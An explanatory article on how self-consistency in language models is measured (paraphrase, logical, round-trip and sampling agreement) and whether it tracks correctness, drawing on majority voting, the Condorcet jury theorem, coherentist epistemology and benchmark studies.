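# Does growing self-consistency in language models track correctness or consistent error?

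## What self-consistency is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. The wording of a question shifts that distribution, so two phrasings of one question can lead to different answers. Two runs of the same phrasing can also give different answers, because the draw is usually random. Self-consistency is the agreement among a model's answers in cases where correct answers would have to agree. Researchers can measure it without an answer key, which makes it attractive when the right answers are hard to obtain or unknown.

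Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra. The five methods below test the model's answer against further answers from the same model. The replies in these examples are invented.

| Test | What the model receives | Reply that agrees with "Sydney" | Reply that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Sydney | Canberra |
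| Negated | "True or false: Sydney is not the capital of Australia." | False | True |
| Multiple choice | The question with the options (A) Canberra, (B) Melbourne, (C) Sydney | C | A |
| Generated, then checked | "Is 'Sydney' the right answer to this question?" | Yes | No |
| Sampled ten times | The original question, ten times over | Sydney ten times | Sydney six times, Canberra three times, Melbourne once |

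A model that gave every reply in the agreeing column would be perfectly self-consistent, even though those replies are all wrong and the correct ones are all in the other column.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of such tests. If a relation P holds among the questions, a relation Q must hold among the true answers, whatever those answers are. The tester checks whether Q also holds among the model's answers. In a rewording test, P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which. Without further assumptions, we cannot infer from consistent answers whether they are true.

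### The kinds of agreement

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model that puts NBC after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and ABC after "Seinfeld premiered on" has contradicted itself. The researchers used only relations with a single right answer, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in the next has made no mistake. They measured correctness separately. For comparison, they included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, which makes it perfectly consistent even though it ignores which person or programme the sentence is about.

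A model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes several requirements for this. Under negation, the model must give opposite verdicts on a statement and its opposite. Under symmetry, its answer must stay the same when two inputs whose order is irrelevant are swapped. Under transitivity, a model that accepts that X implies Y and Y implies Z must accept that X implies Z. Other tests use the laws of probability. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

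Some of these rules are easy to satisfy by chance. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They write each rule as a formula over true-or-false events and calculate how often random assignments would satisfy it. For the rule that two paraphrases must get the same verdict, two of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula, so the chance level is 0.5. To compute the score, they subtract the chance level from the model's probability of satisfying the rule, then divide by one minus the chance level. A model that satisfies the rule with probability 0.8 scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

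In a test of round-trip consistency, one model transforms something and then transforms it back, or generates an answer and then checks it. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in English and then rewrite the code from that description. They use software tests to check whether the new code does the same job as the old. A description that copied the code would produce a perfect but meaningless score. A milder problem is that the surrounding file may make the missing code obvious, so they also run the second step with "TODO: Implement." in place of the description and subtract that score.

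*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) illustrates generate-and-check consistency with a failure by ChatGPT in September 2023, which answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". This kind of consistency can also be achieved trivially, since a checker that approves everything agrees with every answer. For trivia questions, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this by having the model write one correct and one misleading answer (Walter and John, for Bruce Willis's real first name) and then choose between the two, presented in random order.

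Cross-format consistency means that a model gives the same answer when a question is changed from multiple choice to open-ended, laid out differently, or asked in another language. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) tests consistency across languages using the model's own translations, so that both versions of a question depend on the same model.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated random samples that give the model's most common answer. Novikova and colleagues call repeated sampling output-based, as opposed to input-based sampling, which varies the prompt. Sampling agreement depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At high temperature it picks them more often, so part of the measured inconsistency comes from the experimenter's choice of setting. Some published scores combine the two approaches. *Robustness in Large Language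 Models* (2025), for example, describes a consistency rate that can pool predictions across several prompts and random seeds, such as ten prompts and five seeds.

### The property and the voting method

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the name to a way of getting better answers out of a model, and much of the literature has followed them; *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, still uses it in this sense. The technique builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues draw many such solutions at random (40 per question in their main experiments), set the reasoning aside, and return the final answer that occurs most often:

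chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th solution and 1(·) counts one for a match and zero otherwise. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, converge on one answer more than mistaken ones do.

This method is more plainly called majority voting. It returns the most common answer, while sampling agreement measures how often the samples gave that answer. Voting discards this number, so "Sydney" with ten votes out of ten and "Sydney" with four out of ten produce the same result. Voting also requires answers that can be counted as equal, which is why Wang and colleagues limited it to problems with a fixed set of final answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) separately defines conceptual self-consistency as the rate at which a model's generation and its evaluation agree in their use of a concept, a form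 of the round trip.

### Consistent errors and coherent errors

A consistent error is the same wrong answer across samples or rewordings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest definition in common use. It compares the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token) with 15 random samples at temperature 0.5, and counts a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples match it in meaning. Any other error is classed as inconsistent, even if a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" as its greedy answer and in 14 samples, and "Canberra" in only one. The number of errors classed as inconsistent therefore depends heavily on the cut-off.

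The most inconsistent errors look arbitrary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call them confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and then answer KRAS G12D on the next. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors, such as those a model learns from a common misconception in its training text.

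A coherent error, unlike a merely consistent one, is a set of wrong answers that do not contradict each other. For example, a model might hold that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that Canberra is not, and that the capital lies on the coast. All three statements are false, yet all three could be true together. If a model answers "Sydney" on every sample but also places the capital inland, its error is consistent but not coherent, and a logical test would catch it where resampling would not. A model might also give an account free of contradictions in which Sydney is the capital on one run, and another in which Melbourne is the capital on the next, so that its errors are coherent within each run but inconsistent across runs.

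### Putting numbers on agreement

In the last row of the table, six of the ten samples were Sydney, three were Canberra and one was Melbourne, so sampling agreement is 6/10 = 0.6.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, here 45. The six Sydneys form 15 matching pairs and the three Canberras form 3, which gives 18/45 = 0.40. Elazar and colleagues apply this measure to paraphrases. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to five repeated runs and equates it with the observed-agreement term in Fleiss' framework for comparing several human raters. For free text, where exact matches are rare, *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) averages a graded similarity score over the pairs.

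Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. As Farquhar and colleagues describe the procedure, one samples several answers, groups those that entail each other in the context of the question ("Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together), and computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The full version calculates p(c), the probability of meaning c, from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version uses each group's share of the votes, which for the ten samples gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. With ten samples, the value can range from 0 if all the answers are identical to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they are all different. Grouping errors can distort the result. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, so the entropy was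 high although the answers hardly differed.

Pairwise agreement and entropy depend on how the minority votes are split, but sampling agreement does not. If the four minority votes had gone to four different cities, sampling agreement would still be 0.6, but pairwise agreement would fall to 0.33 and entropy would rise to about 1.23. None of the three measures would change if Canberra had received the six votes and Sydney the three.

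### Comparing agreement with correctness

To connect agreement with truth, a study needs questions with known answers, and it can then treat agreement as a confidence score. One standard for such a score is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Expected calibration error sorts the n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

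ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the bins are weighted because they hold different numbers of predictions, and an unweighted sum would count a nearly empty bin as much as a full one. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with a mean sampling agreement of 0.95, of which 48 are right, and another holds 40 answers with a mean agreement of 0.55, of which 22 are right. Mean agreement exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

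AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If two correct answers have agreement 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 1.0 and 0.6, the correct answer ranks higher in two of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. It is this low because the wrong answer with agreement 1.0, a fully consistent error, ranks above both correct answers.

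A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 has a calibration error of zero, but its scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Three things that grow

Claims that consistency rises "with scale" can refer to at least three changes, the oldest of which is an increase in model size. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the original scaling law: the test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers in the network. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 16% if nothing else limits the model. The loss follows similar laws for data and computing power. A later analysis recommended doubling the training text whenever the parameters double, so larger models have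 often trained on more text as well.

The second is post-training, which takes a base model that has learned only to predict text and trains it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. This can change how strongly the model favours one answer without adding parameters.

The third is reasoning at answer time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "inference-time scaling" as letting a model use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before its final answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts repeated sampling, search and verification as inference-time scaling, and by that definition majority voting is a form of it.

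These changes tend to occur together. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions, with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. In post-training, the smaller models learned from the outputs of larger ones, while the flagship models went through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Comparing a small and a large post-trained Qwen3 therefore mixes the effects of size and training method. Trends with size in base models also don't carry over to post-trained ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), base models with more training compute sometimes score below those with less, whereas the best performance attainable after post-training rises much more steadily.

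A cleaner design changes one variable at a time. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, compares three sizes of one model family with reasoning off, and separately runs two other models with reasoning on and off.

### Two questions about the same answers

Even if we separate these effects, "does consistency track correctness?" can mean either how often a consistent answer is right or what share of errors is consistent. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions.

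| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of these, consistent) | 500 (300) | 850 (700) |
| Wrong answers (of these, consistent) | 500 (100) | 150 (90) |
| Share of consistent answers that are right | 75% | 89% |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 20% | 60% |

In this invented data, agreement is a better sign of correctness for the larger model: 89% of its consistent answers are right, compared with 75% for the smaller model. But resampling would expose a much smaller share of the larger model's mistakes, because 60% of them recur every time. A study that reported only one of these results could lead readers to conclude either that growing consistency tracks correctness or that it tracks consistent error. Consistent errors fell from 100 to 90 while their share of all errors tripled, so a rising share does not by itself mean that a model repeats more mistakes than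 its predecessor.

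## When agreement is evidence of truth, in theory

Part of the link between agreement and truth follows from logic alone. Contradictory answers cannot all be right, so disagreement sets a minimum on a model's error rate. Agreement sets no maximum, because matching answers can all be wrong.

### What disagreement and accuracy force

Suppose a model answers each question in two wordings, and let d be the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so the average error rate over both wordings is at least d/2. A model that contradicts itself on 200 of 1,000 pairs has made at least 200 mistakes in 2,000 answers, an error rate of at least 10%. Likewise, when ten samples of the answer to one question split into six for Sydney, three for Canberra and one for Melbourne, at most six can be right. On any question, the error rate among the samples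 is at least one minus the sampling agreement. These bounds hold only if the wordings are equivalent and the question has a single right answer.

Accuracy also sets a lower bound on agreement. If the model answers each of the two wordings correctly with frequency a, it errs on a share 1 − a of the questions under each wording, so at most a share 2(1 − a) of the answer pairs contain an error. In all other pairs both answers are correct and therefore agree, so agreement is at least 1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1.

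| Accuracy on each wording | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column describes a hypothetical model with no tendency to repeat its mistakes. On four-option questions, it is right with probability a, independently for each wording, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, so its agreement is a² + (1 − a)²/3. Its agreement still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 as its accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

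Rising accuracy thus raises consistency by itself, so some of the correlation between the two across models of different sizes is automatic. That correlation also doesn't show whether any one model's consistent answers are more likely to be correct than its other answers.

### What a consistent answer is worth

Within one model, agreement is evidence of correctness if right answers are consistent more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

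odds(right, given consistent) = odds(right) × P(consistent | right) / P(consistent | wrong)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a consistent answer is no more likely to be right than any other answer from that model. Here is another invented pair of models, each answering 1,000 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of these, consistent) | 600 (450) | 850 (800) |
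| Wrong answers (of these, consistent) | 400 (100) | 150 (100) |
| Share of consistent answers that are right | 82% | 89% |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 25% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 | 0.94 / 0.67 ≈ 1.4 |
| AUROC of a consistent/inconsistent flag | 0.75 | 0.64 |

A consistent answer from the large model is more likely to be right than one from the small model, but mainly because the large model is more accurate overall. Learning that an answer is consistent raises the chance that it is right from 60% to 82% for the small model, and only from 85% to 89% for the large one.

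The AUROC declines too. A yes/no flag produces many ties, each counted as half a win, so the AUROC is (1 + P(consistent | right) − P(consistent | wrong)) / 2. This gives (1 + 0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75 for the small model and (1 + 0.94 − 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.64 for the large one.

Each model makes 100 consistent errors. The large model is better because it makes 50 inconsistent errors, compared with the small model's 300, and inconsistent errors are the ones a consistency check can catch. Discarding every inconsistent answer would remove three quarters of the small model's mistakes but only a third of the large model's.

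Estimating the likelihood ratio requires either questions with known answers or an argument about how errors arise, because agreement rates alone do not determine it.

### The jury theorem and its limit

The best-known argument of that kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability p. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.6, the majority among 3 voters is right 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the chance that the majority is right falls towards zero as the number of voters grows.

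Majority voting treats a model's samples as the voters. The difficulty is that p differs from question to question. Imagine three models that answer two-option questions, each with 60% accuracy on a single sample:

- One has p = 0.6 on every question. With enough samples, voting brings it to 100%.
- One is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others. Voting leaves it at 60%.
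- One has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.3 on the other half. Voting takes it to 50%, which is worse than a single sample.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided that no wrong answer gets more. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Accuracy over a benchmark then approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) state this limit in *When More Sampling Hurts* and call it the modal ceiling, although voting with few samples can score above it. For example, the model with p = 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half gets 60% with one sample, but its limit is 50%.

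They measured how accurate voting could get on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 stored solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although the right answer appeared at least once among the samples for 88% of the problems. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems. In the rest of the 45%, the right answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

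The ceiling can rise with model size. On grade-school word problems, with ten thousand samples per problem, Bay and Yearick put it at 87% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The models' single-sample accuracies were 77% and 93%.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, counted how often the vote was wrong on the same 500 competition problems, with nine samples per problem. A wrong answer beat the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. They cut off every solution at 1,024 tokens, so some of these failures may be unfinished solutions rather than mistaken ones.

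#### Correlated votes

We can also describe the variation in p as a correlation between votes. Over a whole benchmark, two samples for the same question tend to be right together or wrong together, because some questions are easy for the model and others hard. If s is the average accuracy, the correlation is

ρ = Var(p) / (s(1 − s))

For the model with p = 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the correlation ρ between votes is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. By a standard result from survey statistics, n votes with this correlation are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.7 here.

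Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.40 in the Llama-3.2-1B data. Nearly all of it reflects differences in difficulty between problems. When they compared separate runs on the same problem, the correlation was 0.0007, so the samples behaved almost exactly like independent draws from a fixed distribution. The value 1/ρ limits how precisely repeated samples can estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark. They warn against reading it as a limit on voting, because that limit depends on which answer is most common.

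For questions with two options, though, ρ gives a rough estimate of the accuracy that voting approaches as votes are added, Φ((s − ½) / √(ρs(1 − s))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.65 and ρ = 0.1, this limit is about 84%, compared with 100% for independent jurors. Polling several different models can raise the limit only to the extent that their errors differ.

#### How fast the vote settles

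Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, work out how quickly voting approaches its limit. They call a question aligned if the model's most probable answer is right, and misaligned otherwise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. On an aligned question, the chance that a vote over x samples gives the wrong answer is at most about

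exp(−x(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

apart from a correction that vanishes as x grows. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the bound falls below 1% after about 90 samples. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.35 it takes about 2,760.

On a misaligned question, the same expression bounds the chance that the vote is right. Li and Long prove a closely related bound for this case. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.3. After 90 samples, the chance that the vote returns "Canberra" is below 1%. With more samples, the vote returns the wrong answer, "Sydney", more consistently.

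The error converges much more slowly when averaged over a dataset than on a typical single question, because a few questions with nearly tied answers account for most of the remaining error. For a broad class of idealised datasets, Feng and colleagues show that the gap between the current error and its limit shrinks in proportion to x^(−1/2), where x is the number of samples, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. Their measurements on free-response questions followed a power law of this kind. On multiple-choice questions, the error often fell and then rose, or rose and then fell. They suggest that multiple-choice errors concentrate on a few options, which produces more misaligned questions, whereas free-response errors spread over many answers.

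If that is right, the same level of agreement is better evidence of correctness on free-response questions than on multiple-choice ones. Two samples that make unrelated mistakes could easily both choose option C, but they are unlikely to both arrive at 4,187.

### Agreeing witnesses in epistemology

Philosophers studied this inference long before language models existed. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. An obvious objection is that many belief systems are coherent but incompatible with each other, so coherence alone seems a poor guide to which is true.

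In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis gave an influential account of how coherence might nevertheless support truth. He imagined witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, he argued that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely", because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. Majority voting relies on the same idea, that wrong answers will tend to differ from one another while correct ones agree.

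Lewis added the condition that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Without it, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche, 2010), no amount of agreement among memories would make them credible. He compared such agreement to the coherence of a novel or a daydream. Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), accepted the witness example but rejected the condition. He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

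On the standard definitions, probability theory favours Lewis. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that a claim A is true. The reports are independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

A witness's report E₁ that A is true has no credibility of its own if the witness is as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and P(A | E₁) = P(A). The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports combined still has a ratio of 1. With a second report E₂, for example, P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). If each report has a ratio above 1, every further agreeing report raises the probability of A.

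Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, uses a simple model of such witnesses. Each is completely reliable with probability r. Otherwise the witness is guessing, and makes the claim H with a probability equal to its prior probability h. After two matching reports, the probability of the claim is

P(H | E₁, E₂) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, so h = 0.1, and r = 0.3. One accusation raises the probability that the accused suspect is guilty from 10% to 37%, and a second accusation of the same suspect raises it to 76%. If r = 0, the probability stays at 10%.

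#### Are a model's samples independent witnesses?

Repeated samples are independent of each other once the model and the question are fixed. But Lewis's argument depends on independence once the truth is fixed, which samples from one model generally lack. For example, we know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but if a model's first sample is "Sydney", a second "Sydney" becomes more likely, because the first is evidence that the model tends to give that answer.

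In the extreme case, a model always gives the same right answer to 60% of questions and the same wrong answer to each of the rest. One sample has a 60% chance of being right, and ten identical samples have the same chance, so their agreement adds no evidence. Rewording the question makes agreement informative only if it makes the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

#### The impossibility results

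Even if the witnesses are independent and have some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) show this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* by comparing two sets of three claims, each claim from its own source. The probabilities below describe the claims before anyone has reported them.

| | Set A | Set B |
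|---|---|---|
| No claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all are true after the reports, reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| The same, reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At reliability 0.9, a source is a tenth as likely to report a claim when the claim is false as when it is true. At 0.5, it is half as likely. When sources are very reliable, it is unlikely that two or three of the reported claims are false, so the main remaining risk is a single false claim, which is greater for Set A. When sources are less reliable, two false claims remain a serious possibility, which lowers Set B's probability of being true. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true than the other at one of the two reliabilities.

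Olsson proves a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. In his formula, with r = 0.3, the accusation is true with probability 76% if the witnesses agree on one suspect out of ten, and 78% if they agree on one out of two. With r = 0.5 the order reverses, and the probabilities are 93% and 90%. A measure that rates agreement on a more specific claim as more coherent therefore fails when r = 0.3, and a measure that rates it as less coherent fails when r = 0.5. Olsson shows that the only measures that avoid this problem give every such pair of matching reports the same score, whatever the prior probability of the claim.

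Both theorems are compatible with the idea that agreement among independent, credible witnesses makes a claim more probable. They show that how much more probable depends on the reliability of the sources as well as the content of their reports. Li and Long similarly conclude that, for language models, a strong majority can show that the vote is stable, but measuring its accuracy requires questions with known answers.

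#### Coherentist replies

Defenders of coherentism have challenged several of the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. If some sets can't be compared, a measure that leaves them unranked could still track truth among the others. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued against BonJour on this point, later rejected the standard definitions of independence and of a report without credibility. According to Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer showed that coherence can raise probability under his alternative conditions, but not that it must.

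Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility and argues that coherentists can allow for it. Coherentists hold that a belief needs support from other beliefs to be justified, but a report might make a claim more probable without justifying it. This reply preserves coherentism as a theory of justification but gives up BonJour's stronger claim about witnesses. Under this view, agreement between a language model's answers would add evidence of the truth only if each answer were already some evidence on its own.

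In *Coherence as a heuristic*, Angere (2008) looks for a weaker connection between coherence and truth, treating coherence as a rule of thumb for when we have only partial knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in his computer simulations, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, though by different margins. How well this rule works for language models depends on how often their mistakes agree.

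## Benchmark evidence: rewording the question

Since 2021, researchers who reworded benchmark questions have mostly found that larger models give more consistent answers. Whether those answers are also more often correct depends on the benchmark, the models sampled, and what counts as the same answer.

### Early tests with facts

In Elazar and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank tests, larger models gave consistent answers across paraphrases more often. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, removed ambiguous duplicates from that dataset and used it to test Meta's LLaMA models. Consistency, measured as pairwise agreement, rose from 0.67 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.71 for the 65-billion-parameter one, or about one percentage point per doubling in size, with smaller gains among the larger models.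 Accuracy on the standard wording rose from 0.67 to 0.75, but even the largest model was right under every wording for only 43% of the facts.

Retrieving facts improved consistency more than increasing model size did. Atlas, a model that retrieves passages from Wikipedia before it answers, reached a consistency of 0.74 with only 330 million parameters. When it ran without retrieval, which it had not been trained to do, its consistency fell to 0.60 and its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.41.

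### TruthfulQA and inverse scaling

Accuracy and consistency rose together in those tests, but not on TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans built this benchmark of 817 questions around common misconceptions, such as what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. In 2022 they reported that larger models gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. This is probably because predicting human text well includes predicting the false things people often write, and a small model may not have learned the misconception.

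Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, gave nearly 4,000 paraphrases of these questions to OPT, a family of base models, and used a classifier to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Agreement rose from 28% for the smallest model (125 million parameters) to 38% for the one with 2.7 billion, with a dip to 17% in between. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell from 40% to 35%.

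Raj and colleagues concluded that consistency and accuracy are unrelated, but they based this on correlations from a single model, OPT-2.7B. The correlations were between −0.25 and −0.09 for the three measures of agreement that best matched human judgement. The result was different across models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was both the most accurate (59%) and the most consistent (62%), though they tested it on only 100 questions.

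A follow-up with eight models, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), again described consistency and accuracy as independent. It also compared consistency over all answers with consistency over accurate answers alone. Only text-davinci-003, a post-trained version of GPT-3, was clearly more consistent when it was right, with agreement across paraphrases of 54% over all answers and 60% over accurate ones. For the smallest OPT model, the figures were 4% and 1%.

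Larger models now score higher on TruthfulQA, reversing the earlier inverse scaling. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on a sample of TruthfulQA questions and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy without reasoning rose from 20% at 0.6 billion parameters to 65% at 32 billion. With reasoning, the largest model scored 82%, the highest in the study, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

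The share of false answers still partly follows the old pattern. Without reasoning, it rose from 29% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 4 billion, then fell to 24% at 32 billion. The smallest model declined to answer half of the questions and the 4-billion-parameter model only about a quarter, so the 4-billion-parameter model gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### When small models look consistent

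Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, compared far more models, 34 in all. They took about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, covering school science, reading comprehension, common sense and academic subjects, and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. Every model answered the original and all five paraphrases, with the options in the same order. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70–85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

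For each model on each benchmark, Lunardi and colleagues compared accuracy with the share of questions that got the same answer across all rewordings. The correlation was +0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate. The researchers suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but note that this does not explain why the most consistent of these models are also the most often wrong.

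The accuracy scores suggest an explanation. Six of the small models have almost identical results on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|
| ARC-C | 22% |
| HellaSwag | 25% |
| MMLU | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | 27% |
| RACE | 22–23% |
| SciQ | 25–26% |

These models come from several developers and range from 560 million to about 12 billion parameters. They score 22% on one benchmark and 27% on another, whereas random guessing would score about 25% on every benchmark. If they always picked the same option, they would all score exactly the share of questions on which that option is right. They would also be perfectly consistent, because rewording the question would never change their answers. The prompt may have encouraged this. Its only example tells the model to reply with 1 if the first option is correct, and a weak model could copy that number.

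Six such models would supply roughly a quarter of the data points in the small-model group, which is enough to reverse a trend. For example, three models with accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and consistencies of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 have a correlation of 1. Adding two models that always choose the first option, each with an accuracy of 0.24 and a consistency of 1, changes the correlation to −0.37. The −0.51 may therefore be due more to a few models that ignored the questions than to small models in general. Recalculating it without the six would show whether this is the case.

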